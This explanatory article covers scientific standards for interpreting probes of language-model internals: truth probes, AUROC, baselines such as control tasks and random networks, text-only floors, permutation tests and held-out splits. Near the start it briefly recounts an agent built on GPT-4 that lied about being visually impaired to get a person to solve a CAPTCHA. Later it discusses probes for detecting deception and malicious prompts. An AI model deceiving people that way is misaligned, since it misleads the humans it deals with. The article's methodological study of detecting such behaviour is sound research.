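# Scientific standards for claims about reading model internals: negative results, held-out evaluation and reproducibility

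## What a probe measures and what is claimed from it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Many of its results are claims that a tool can read some property from the numbers inside a language model, such as whether a statement is true, whether the model is lying, or what word it is about to produce. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from those numbers.

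Such readings would be useful because a model's text is weak evidence of how the model arrived at it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which an agent built on that model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be visually impaired. The agent's written scratchpad revealed the lie, but a working truth probe would have detected it without the scratchpad.

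### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns high probability to "Louisiana" and low probability to "banana". To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers.

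Each layer does two things. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "in" comes to carry something about New Orleans. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector; both add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, therefore write the vector at layer ℓ as a running sum:

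h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and each bracket is what one layer added. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, which most probes take as input. Because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, the activation at the period that ends a sentence can hold information about the whole sentence. And because each layer adds to the stream, what an early layer added may still be there many layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

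### Fitting a linear probe

Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to 2015 work on word vectors and grammar. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio then applied linear probes to image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the method to truthfulness in 2023.

The first step is to collect labeled texts. Marks and Tegmark built datasets from templates. One template is "The city of [city] is in [country]", another gives English meanings for Spanish words, and another compares two numbers. They used only simple, uncontroversial statements that their models, from Meta's Llama-2 family, would very likely get right. They took "truth" to mean only factual truth, not whether a model is deceiving someone or gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one.

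Marks and Tegmark then ran each statement through the model and saved one activation, which for the 13-billion-parameter version was the residual stream at layer 15 over the closing punctuation. The position matters because the strongest pattern in activations at a statement's last word sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. The layer matters too. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), truth probes were most accurate in the middle layers for every model and dataset.

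The researcher then fits a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in the activation h, and a single number b, the bias:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the statement is true. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the fit gave w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. For a statement with h = (2, 1), the sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. For one with h = (0.5, 1.5), the sum is −1.25, and p is about 0.22.

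There is more than one way to choose w. Logistic regression picks the w and b that make the labels in the fitting data most probable. Marks and Tegmark's own method, the mass-mean probe, is cruder and sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. (They center the data first, so they need no b.) With either method, the points where p = 0.5 form a hyperplane, and w is perpendicular to it. This is what "truth direction" means geometrically, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains.

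Last, the researcher scores the probe on texts it was not fitted to. This is necessary because a linear probe with more weights than examples can nearly always separate the examples it was fitted to, even if the labels are random. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, while a linear probe has thousands of weights, one for each number in an activation. Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe to a random 80% of a dataset and scored it on the remaining 20%. When they tested a probe on a different dataset, they used all of that dataset.

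### Accuracy and AUROC

Two numbers do most of the scoring. Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe puts on the right side of a threshold, usually p = 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves; the area under it equals that probability.)

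Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.6 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies three of the five correctly, an accuracy of 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the accuracy to 80% without changing the probe. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true statement scores higher, with ties counted as half. Here the true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

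Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order.

Accuracy and AUROC can disagree widely. If 95 of 100 statements are true, a probe that gives every statement the same high score has an accuracy of 95% but an AUROC of 0.5. If all five scores in the example are halved, as might happen on unfamiliar text, their ranking doesn't change and the AUROC is still 0.83. But every score is now below 0.5, so the probe classifies every statement as false and accuracy drops to 40%. A probe used as an alarm needs a threshold that stays reliable, which AUROC does not measure.

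### Other readouts

Each probe is trained on labeled texts to answer one question. Three other kinds of readout work without a label for each text and, in some cases, without a question chosen in advance.

A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. This produces a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would output if computation stopped at that layer. The Jacobian lens, a related method from 2026, first corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers.

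A sparse autoencoder is a pair of small networks. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer vector in which nearly all entries are zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original activation from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in the longer vector is called a "feature", and researchers name it afterwards by looking at the texts that give it a large value.

A verbalizer describes activations in sentences. One method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into the middle of a prompt and has a language model continue the text. Another, LatentQA, fine-tunes a model on activations paired with questions and answers about them.

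### Four claims from one score

Suppose the truth probe scores 95% on the statements left out of its fitting. Belinkov found that authors had taken good scores of this kind as a sign of the quality of the representation, of how readable or extractable the information is, and sometimes of how the model does its task, often without defining any of these terms. Sorted by strength, there are four claims that people make from such a score:

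1. Truth is decodable from the activations.
2. The probe reads truth, and not something that goes along with truth in the data.
3. The reading holds for kinds of statement that the fitting data did not contain.
4. The model uses what the probe reads when it produces its output.

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein arrived at a similar set by asking what a representation must be like before it makes sense to call it a belief. Their standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy is close to the first claim and use to the fourth. Coherence (the reading should flip when someone adds "not" and stay the same after a rephrasing) and uniformity (it should work the same way for cities as for numbers) together cover the third. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four as matters of degree, which seems right for the claims about probes too.

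The first claim is weaker than it sounds. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, contrast the broad idea that researchers usually start from, that a model has developed a notion of some property and encodes it because it helps, with what a probing study can test. The testable version is that the representation has features that

1. predict the property,
2. can be picked up by a stated family of functions, such as linear ones,
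3. after a stated kind of training on a stated dataset,
4. and still predict it on examples left out of that training,
5. better than a baseline representation does.

"Llama-2 represents truth" leaves out parts two to five. The second part is needed because an activation may preserve the entire sentence, and a powerful enough probe could then work out anything that can be inferred from the sentence itself. Hewitt and Liang compare this to a camera, which hasn't learned to recognize objects just because a neural network can label its photographs. Their control tasks, which give words random labels, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. The claim that truth is decodable fails if the probe's score on held-out statements falls to chance, or if a baseline, such as a probe trained on the activations of an untrained network, does just as well. But a low score doesn't establish that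 the model lacks the property, because this kind of probe may have been too simple to find it at this layer.

None of the five parts deals with the second claim. A probe can satisfy all of them by reading something that happens to coincide with truth, and the most obvious candidate is the probability of the text. In the dataset about cities, the truth of a statement and the log probability that the largest Llama-2 model assigns to it correlate at 0.85, so a probe for probable text would do fairly well as a truth probe. Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate truth from probability. The model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false, and in the negated dataset the correlation is −0.63. They also fitted probes to nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Those probes did well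 on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, and worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. The probes fitted to true and false statements generalized much better, so they cannot be reading probability alone.

A probe's accuracy could also come from surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by fitting a classifier to word patterns alone, without activations. When fitted to the plain and negated city statements and tested on negated Spanish translations, the classifier scored 0.50, compared with published accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 for Marks and Tegmark's probes.

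The second claim would be refuted by a set of statements on which truth and some correlated property differ and the probe follows the correlated property. Some of these properties are very hard to separate from truth, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and settled truths also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point in general, and Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot tell truth from "commonly believed" in their own data. The second claim can never be proved conclusively, but it gets stronger as researchers rule out specific alternatives.

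The usual difficulty for the third claim is negation. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained "Paris is the capital of France" but no statements with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) later reported that probes fitted to simple affirmative facts were near perfect on such facts from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. A probe from layer 6 and one from a middle layer could therefore score equally well on the original data but perform very differently on negated statements.

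Some probes do generalize to new kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes only to statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and in the two larger Llama-2 models these probes classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. But failure on a single new kind of statement refutes an unrestricted version of the third claim, provided the model itself can distinguish true from false statements of that kind. A careful author therefore lists the kinds tested and limits the claim to them.

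Either the second or the third claim can be true without the other. A probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed might transfer to every topic tested without detecting whether the statement is true. A model might also encode the truth of plain and negated statements along different directions, which Marks and Tegmark considered as one explanation of their data. A probe for the plain statements would then detect their truth but fail on the negated ones.

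A classification score cannot settle the fourth claim, that the model uses the information, because information can be present in the residual stream without any later layer using it. Testing this claim requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along the probe's direction and checked whether the model now labeled them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. Using the 13-billion-parameter model and probes fitted to the city statements, they got 0.77 with the mass-mean direction and 0.13 with the logistic-regression direction, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. If shifting activations along a direction or removing it doesn't change the output, that is evidence against the claim for that direction, though the model may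 hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

A large effect does not establish the second claim either. In the same experiment, the mass-mean direction from the likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though that text contained no factual statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because the test used Spanish translations, where probable and true statements nearly coincide. They list the result among the questions they could not answer.

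## Baselines: what a probe score has to beat

A probe can score well on held-out statements even if the model contributed nothing. The wording of the statements may reveal the label, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels. A baseline measures how much of the score such an explanation could account for. The researcher removes some of what the model could have contributed, refits the probe and compares the two scores.

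Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised the most general form of the problem. A language model computes each activation H from the input text X and from nothing else. The mutual information I(T; H) is the number of bits that knowing H saves, on average, in guessing a property T, with no limit on how clever the guessing is. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality,

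I(T; H) ≤ I(T; X)

so an activation never holds more information about T than the text does. If a layer preserves the whole text, the two quantities are equal for every property. This is the problem behind Hewitt and Liang's camera comparison: with enough examples, a strong enough probe does equally well on a trained model, on a random network that preserves the text, and on the raw text. (For truth it would need a vast number of labeled statements, because it would have to learn geography and Spanish from the labels.)

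Taken literally, this leaves nothing for probing to discover. In practice, researchers use weak probes and limited data, so they measure how easily a particular kind of probe can extract the information. That is reasonable to measure, but the result depends on the probe as well as the model.

### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks to separate the two. A control task keeps the texts, the activations and the type of probe but replaces the labels. The main case in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, an English corpus in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Hewitt and Liang drew one of these tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be labeled a preposition.

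No model can have learned such labels in advance. The probe can learn them, though, if the activations let it recognize the word, because it only has to memorize one arbitrary tag per word. This works on held-out sentences too, as long as the word also occurred in the training sentences. The researcher fits a new probe to the random labels and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

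If selectivity is low, the probe could have earned much of its real score by recognizing words and memorizing their usual tags.

A less accurate probe can be better evidence of what a layer encodes. Several studies of ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers, had found that probes on the first layer tagged parts of speech more accurately than probes on the second. Hewitt and Liang also found the first layer ahead, by 0.6 percentage points, but its selectivity (accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random ones) was 5.4 points lower. The first-layer probe must therefore have been 6.0 points more accurate on the random tags, which it could learn only by memorizing words. Since word identity also helps with real tagging, easier access to it could account for the whole 0.6-point lead. The second layer's score owes less to memorized words, so it is stronger evidence that the layer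 encodes something about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang concluded only that the selectivity figures reopen the question of which layer is better.

A multilayer-perceptron probe was about as accurate on a random baseline, Proj0 (97.1%), as on ELMo's second layer (97.0%), so accuracy alone showed no benefit from training. But probes on the second layer were 10.8 points more selective, so they must have relied less on word identity and more on something the trained layer supplied.

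Selectivity also helps in choosing a probe. Moving from a linear probe to a multilayer perceptron raised tagging accuracy slightly but greatly reduced selectivity. Shrinking the perceptron's hidden layer from the usual several hundred units to 10 restored much of the selectivity and kept accuracy high. The usual regularization methods, which reduce overfitting, did not help.

Control tasks are less useful for truth probes. If every statement in a dataset is different, a probe trained on randomly labeled statements can't memorize anything that helps on held-out statements, so control accuracy will be near 50% for any probe. A researcher would have to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as the name of a country. Control tasks also measure only memorization, so they won't show whether a probe relies on statement length when true statements happen to be longer than false ones.

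### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replied to the information-theoretic objection by changing what the researcher measures. Their measure is the fewest bits one person needs to send the labels to another when both already have the activations. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the shorter the message can be.

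In the version called online coding, the sender divides the n labels into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n. The first block goes out without any help from a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both people then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, use its probabilities to encode the next block, refit on everything sent, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1

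where θᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ examples. A label to which the probe gives probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gives 0.5 costs a full bit.

Sending 1,000 true-or-false labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. With the first model's activations, the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples, so the message takes 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. With the second model's activations, the probe stays at 0.5 until it has seen 500 examples, then reaches 0.9, and the message takes about 576 bits. The two probes have identical accuracy when trained on enough data, but the second message is longer because its probe had to learn more of the task from the labels.

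Description length counts the bits needed to encode the labels given a representation, including the bits needed to learn how to predict them. The raw text contains at least as much information about the labels as any representation computed from it (the data-processing inequality), but it may still give a very long code because the labels can be hard to learn from it. Random tags also give a long code, because the probe has to memorize them word by word. Voita and Titov found that accuracy often barely favored trained representations over random ones, and that description length separated them more clearly. Description length still depends on the kind of probe, and a crude cue in the wording also gives a short code, so even when it replaces accuracy as the score, it has to be compared with baselines.

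### The same probe on an untrained network

The random-network baseline keeps the architecture, texts and labels but replaces the learned weights with random numbers. The researcher must fit a new probe to the random network's activations, because a probe fitted to the trained model would fail on any other network.

A random network is a surprisingly strong baseline because its activations preserve much of the information in the text. Its layers still turn different words into different vectors, and its attention still mixes earlier words into later positions. *How High Is 0.6?* cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes on random encoders reached high accuracy.

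The same check applies to readouts without labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran it on sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers often score automatically. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in some passages are ones where the feature is active. The feature's score is the AUROC of these judgments.

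Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three kinds of random network:

- the model at step 0, before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian distribution of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place.

They also ran the trained model on noise, drawing a new random vector for every token so that no word had a consistent embedding. They scored 100 randomly chosen features for each autoencoder.

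In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise were near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. So a high average score is not evidence that the features come from anything the model learned.

One possible reason is that multiplying by random weights preserves sparse structure already in the input. Suppose an activation x is a mixture of a few active features out of many, so x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but z stays the same, so an autoencoder could still find it. Heap and colleagues showed in toy models that random networks can preserve sparse structure and may even make their inputs sparser, but they did not establish which effect explains their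 result.

Heap and colleagues did separate the trained networks from the random ones with a different measurement, how widely each feature's activity spreads over distinct tokens. In random networks, most features responded to one token or a few at every depth. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual averages cannot show whether sparse autoencoders find anything in trained models, not that they find nothing. Their result may also apply only to text, since Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders trained on chess-playing transformers recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

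The type of random network also matters. On several metrics, the networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 network did, perhaps because redrawing preserved the overall size of the weights. A researcher who compares only with step 0 may therefore be using the weaker baseline.

### The embedding layer

The layer-0 baseline is a new probe fitted to h₀, the model's trained token vectors before any layer has added to them, instead of h_ℓ, the residual stream at layer ℓ. If the two probes score equally well, attention and the MLPs have contributed nothing that this kind of probe can use.

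A layer-0 baseline can be worthless if the probe reads from the wrong token position. Marks and Tegmark used the closing period, which has the same layer-0 vector whatever comes before it, so a probe there would score exactly at chance and make any later layer look good. A fairer baseline averages the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in the text, which gives the probe the words without their order or any interaction between them. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses this version.

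Comparing two separate probes can also be unfair to the deeper layer. That layer may have discarded some information about word identity while adding information from context, and a single score combines the loss and the gain. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this by fitting one probe to the embeddings B and another to B and the deeper activation H joined together. For a numerical target,

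gain = R²(B, H) − R²(B)

where R² is the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Deeper layers turned out to add more than the separate comparisons had suggested.

Token embeddings are learned during training, so the vector for "Paris" may already contain information about France. A probe that only matches the score of a layer 0 probe may therefore still have read knowledge that the model learned, though not a computation on the sentence.

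### Text-only classifiers

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the probe's own texts, labels and split, using features of the wording instead of the model's activations. A common choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words or short character sequences, each weighted by how often it occurs in that text and how rare it is in others. Because this baseline doesn't need the model, anyone with the dataset can run it, even years after publication. TF-IDF can also serve as a baseline for the Jacobian lens. For a verbalizer, the equivalent baseline is the same describing model without the activation.

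Pranjal Garg did so for several well-known studies in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint from October 2026. The title refers to the fact that an R² of 0.6 might be nearly all that a dataset allows, or no more than the spelling of a name provides. Garg therefore places every score between a floor and a ceiling. Let T be the target, I the full input, and O some restricted description of it, such as counts of character sequences. Then

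floor: ρ_O² = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling: ρ_I² = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is how much the target varies across examples, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much of that variation remains, on average, once O is known. The floor is thus the best R² anyone could get from O alone, and the ceiling is the best from the whole input. The distance between them is the headroom, and a probe with score R_H² recovers this share of it:

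U_H = (R_H² − ρ_O²) / (ρ_I² − ρ_O²)

On two datasets for scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, the raw probe scores were far apart, but U_H, the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered, was almost the same. On the first dataset, the probe scored 0.81, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.97, so U_H is 0.57. On the second, it scored 0.57, with a floor of 0.13 and the same ceiling, so U_H is 0.52.

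The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, a task for which both reference points have exact values. The shifted data contained less information about the target, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² also fell, from 0.64 to 0.40, but its share of the headroom went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score didn't indicate a damaged representation.

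For the published language-model probes, Garg could not estimate a ceiling and set it to 1, the maximum. To compute each floor, Garg fitted linear and nonlinear models to the text features, picked the one that did best on a validation split of the probe's training data, and scored it once on the test data. Paired values in the table are for a smaller and a larger Llama-2 model.

| Target | Score | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
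|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | R² | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Dates of news headlines | R² | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |
| Othello board, black/white/empty | accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, mine/theirs/empty | accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to Spanish translations | accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 |
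| Age of the user | accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The place and date probes come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who reported that Llama-2 represents space and time. The spelling of a name is enough to predict much about where in the world it is, but the probes predict location much better. In New York City, where names often contain a borough or a street number, the probes did not do much better than spelling alone, and the smaller model's probe did worse.

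The Othello rows concern Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game. Li and colleagues (2022) had probed it for the state of each square and concluded that it contains a model of the board. Garg's floor is computed from the record of who placed a disc on which square, without accounting for discs flipped by later moves. A linear probe for black, white or empty scored below that floor. To check whether the activations added anything, Garg joined them to the placement features, and accuracy went from 0.768 to 0.767. When the squares were relabeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, as Nanda and colleagues (2023) had proposed, a linear probe reached 0.99, which requires information about the flips. The evidence for a board model is therefore much stronger with the player-relative labels than with the black and white ones.

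Chen and colleagues (2024) read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chat model with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. All four accuracies fall within the 95% confidence intervals of the text-only baselines. Those baselines are high because language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and the attribute showed in the text. A classifier's accuracy dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was fitted to conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2, so some of the cue was the writing model's style. The chat model may still represent its user, but testing that would require conversations that do not reveal the attribute.

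Within the two datasets of number comparisons, wording alone predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a truth probe's high score there means little. But a text classifier fitted to those comparisons performs at chance on Spanish translations, so wording cannot account for the transfer that Marks and Tegmark reported. Garg concludes that the text cannot explain three claims (worldwide coordinates, the flips in Othello, and truth across datasets) and largely explains three others (locations in New York City, the black-and-white Othello board, and user attributes). Some of the date probes fall in between.

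The negative verdicts are safer than the positive ones. A better text classifier would raise the baselines, which could overturn a positive verdict but could only make the New York City probes look worse. A positive verdict also shows only that the probe adds something to the features used in the baseline. In the Spanish translations, truth nearly coincides with the probability of the text, which counts of character sequences do not capture. The 0.94 in the table therefore measures what the probe adds to wording, and some of it could still reflect probability instead of truth.

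### Shuffled labels

A permutation null measures how high a score chance could produce, given the number of examples, the number of weights in the probe and any search over layers. The researcher shuffles the labels across the texts, repeats the entire fitting procedure, including the choice of layer, and records the score. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + B)

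If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Unlike a control task, shuffling leaves no pattern that a probe could memorize and reuse on held-out texts.

The bootstrap, which here keeps the fitted probe and resamples only the test items, saves time but misses the variation that comes from fitting the probe. In Braun's simulations without any real effect, it raised a false alarm in up to 8.7% of runs, although a test at the 5% level should do so in at most 5%. A permutation test that refitted the probe raised one in 2.0% to 2.5% of runs.

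Refitting a probe for each shuffle of the labels can take little computation. With ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, the held-out predictions equal a matrix times the vector of labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so each shuffle takes a single multiplication. For 1,000 items per group, Braun ran 2,000 shuffles in 2.4 seconds, after 6.5 seconds of preparation. Refitting from scratch each time would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

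A small p-value rules out only chance. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the wording as well as to the activations, so a probe that picks up only the wording will easily beat probes trained on shuffled labels.

### A control in two parts

Braun's problem required both kinds of check. Braun wanted to detect benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training, by fitting a probe to tell suspect texts from texts the model has not seen. But any two collections of text are likely to differ in other ways. In WikiMIA, a common dataset for this purpose, the "seen" texts come from before a cutoff date and the "unseen" texts from after it. Braun's surface classifier separated them with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of about 0.86.

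The control in *Excess Separability* therefore has two parts. One is the familiar rerun with random labels. The other is the strongest classifier that Braun could build from surface differences. It combines averaged layer-0 vectors, TF-IDF on character sequences, simple counts such as length and the share of digits, and statistics on how probable a separate language model finds each text. Excess separability at layer ℓ is the probe's balanced accuracy minus that of the surface classifier:

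Δ_ℓ = BA_ℓ − BA_surface

Braun then found that this subtraction can produce a false positive. In simulations with no contamination, a test on the largest Δ_ℓ gave a false positive in 3% of runs when the surface classifier had 96 features, the same as the number of activation dimensions. The rate rose to 53% with 400 features and 99% with 1,200. The larger classifiers had too many weights to fit well on the same number of texts, so their accuracy dropped from 0.65 to 0.57, which made the probe appear to have an advantage. The same problem could weaken a text-only floor that uses thousands of character sequences and a few hundred statements, which is another reason to treat Garg's floors as minimums.

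Braun's remedy was to test how the probe's accuracy changes with depth instead of how high it is. If the layers get weights w_ℓ that sum to zero, the surface term cancels:

Σ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_surface) = Σ w_ℓ BA_ℓ

This approach cannot detect a property that is equally easy to read at every layer. It also requires knowing how probe accuracy would change with depth if the texts differed only in surface features. Braun estimated this by splitting the unseen texts into two groups with different surface features and training a probe to tell them apart. On WikiMIA, the probe's accuracy varied by as much as 29 percentage points between layers of the same model, so assuming it was the same at every layer would have been badly wrong.

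The estimate also turned out to be unreliable. Braun applied the method to models whose developers had deliberately inserted a random subset of a benchmark's questions into the training data, either 7 or 50 times. Only one of four tests looked significant (p = 0.0075), for the model trained on the questions 7 times. But when Braun re-estimated the depth profile from different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test statistic did under shuffling. Including that variation raised p to 0.0745, and Braun reported no detection. A baseline score needs its own margin of error, which sometimes decides the comparison. The larger Llama-2 model's probe for New York City scored 0.36 against a floor of 0.33, but the floor's 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the probe's score.

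## Held-out data: splits, leakage and format confounds

A probe's lead over its baseline also depends on which texts the researcher holds out. If the held-out texts closely resemble the training texts, the probe can score well by using features that wouldn't help it on other texts. The table ranks six kinds of held-out test, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Held-out test | What a good score rules out | What could still explain it |
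|---|---|---|
| Random split | Memorizing individual texts | Template, topic, format, source |
| Split by template or source | Recognizing particular templates or sources | Topic, or a format that all the templates share |
| New topic | Vocabulary tied to the old topic | A format common to both topics |
| New format | Layout and phrasing of the old format | Habits of the people who built both sets |
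| New dataset by other authors | Quirks of one group's data | A confound present in both datasets |
| Test set locked until the analysis is fixed | Picking whatever happens to score best on the test | Any confound in the locked data |

The last row is about when the researcher looks at the data, so a lock can be added to any of the other five tests. A random split does not test whether a result holds on new templates, even if it is locked.

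### Splitting by template

Suppose a researcher writes 50 templates, fills each with 20 different names, and randomly picks 800 of the 1,000 prompts for training and leaves 200 for testing. On average, each template has 16 prompts in the training set and 4 in the test set. The probability that at least one template has all 20 of its prompts in the test set is below one in a trillion, so the training set almost certainly includes every template. If 25 templates produce only lies and the other 25 only honest answers, a probe that recognizes templates will score 100% on this test and do no better than chance on new templates.

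The remedy is to hold out ten whole templates. This still leaves 200 test prompts, but a probe that gets one template wrong will probably get all 20 prompts built from it wrong, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling templates instead of prompts. When there are few groups, cross-validation makes better use of them by holding out each in turn. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with eight types of scenario, training on seven and testing on the eighth.

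That study also fits separate probes to its Chinese and English texts. Otherwise the translation of a held-out scenario could end up in the training data. This would be leakage, in which information about the test items influences the fitting. Duplicates can also cause leakage, as can centering the activations with an average that includes the test set. The effect can be tiny. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found five repeated prompts in a 400-item dataset, and keeping copies on the same side of the split lowered a text classifier's AUROC only from 0.994 to 0.993.

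### New topics, formats and datasets

In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) measured how much a probe's score depends on how the data are split. They fitted linear probes to the activations of image models to predict 211 attributes of objects, such as having four legs. A random split puts mammals in both training and test data, so a probe can do well on legs by recognizing mammals. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall, minus what random guessing would get. For one model, SigLIP, the average score was 45 on a random split, 39.9 when whole clusters of similar objects stayed together, and 32.1 when whole categories did. Some of the drop may occur because holding out a category also removes variety from the training data, which makes the attributes harder to learn. The remaining 32.1 suggests that the probes learned something about the attributes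 that carries over to unrelated objects.

A test set on a new topic can still share the training set's format. Nyoma (2026) reports in *Rift* that a deception probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about science and history, but every lie followed the same roleplay prompt, while the honest questions were short and direct.

Holding out a whole dataset changes topic, format and authors at once. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets, containing 105,000 prompts in total, to test probes that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to get around a model's safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets for six of the datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUROC was 0.912.

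The official test sets did not guard against shortcuts because they came from the same sources as the training data. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a probe could label these prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Accuracy was also 12.5 points lower on five datasets with both labels when the dataset was held out, so single-label datasets do not fully explain the problem. Some held-out datasets also contained kinds of attack that were rare in the others, so the gap measures the combined effect of shortcuts and unfamiliar attacks.

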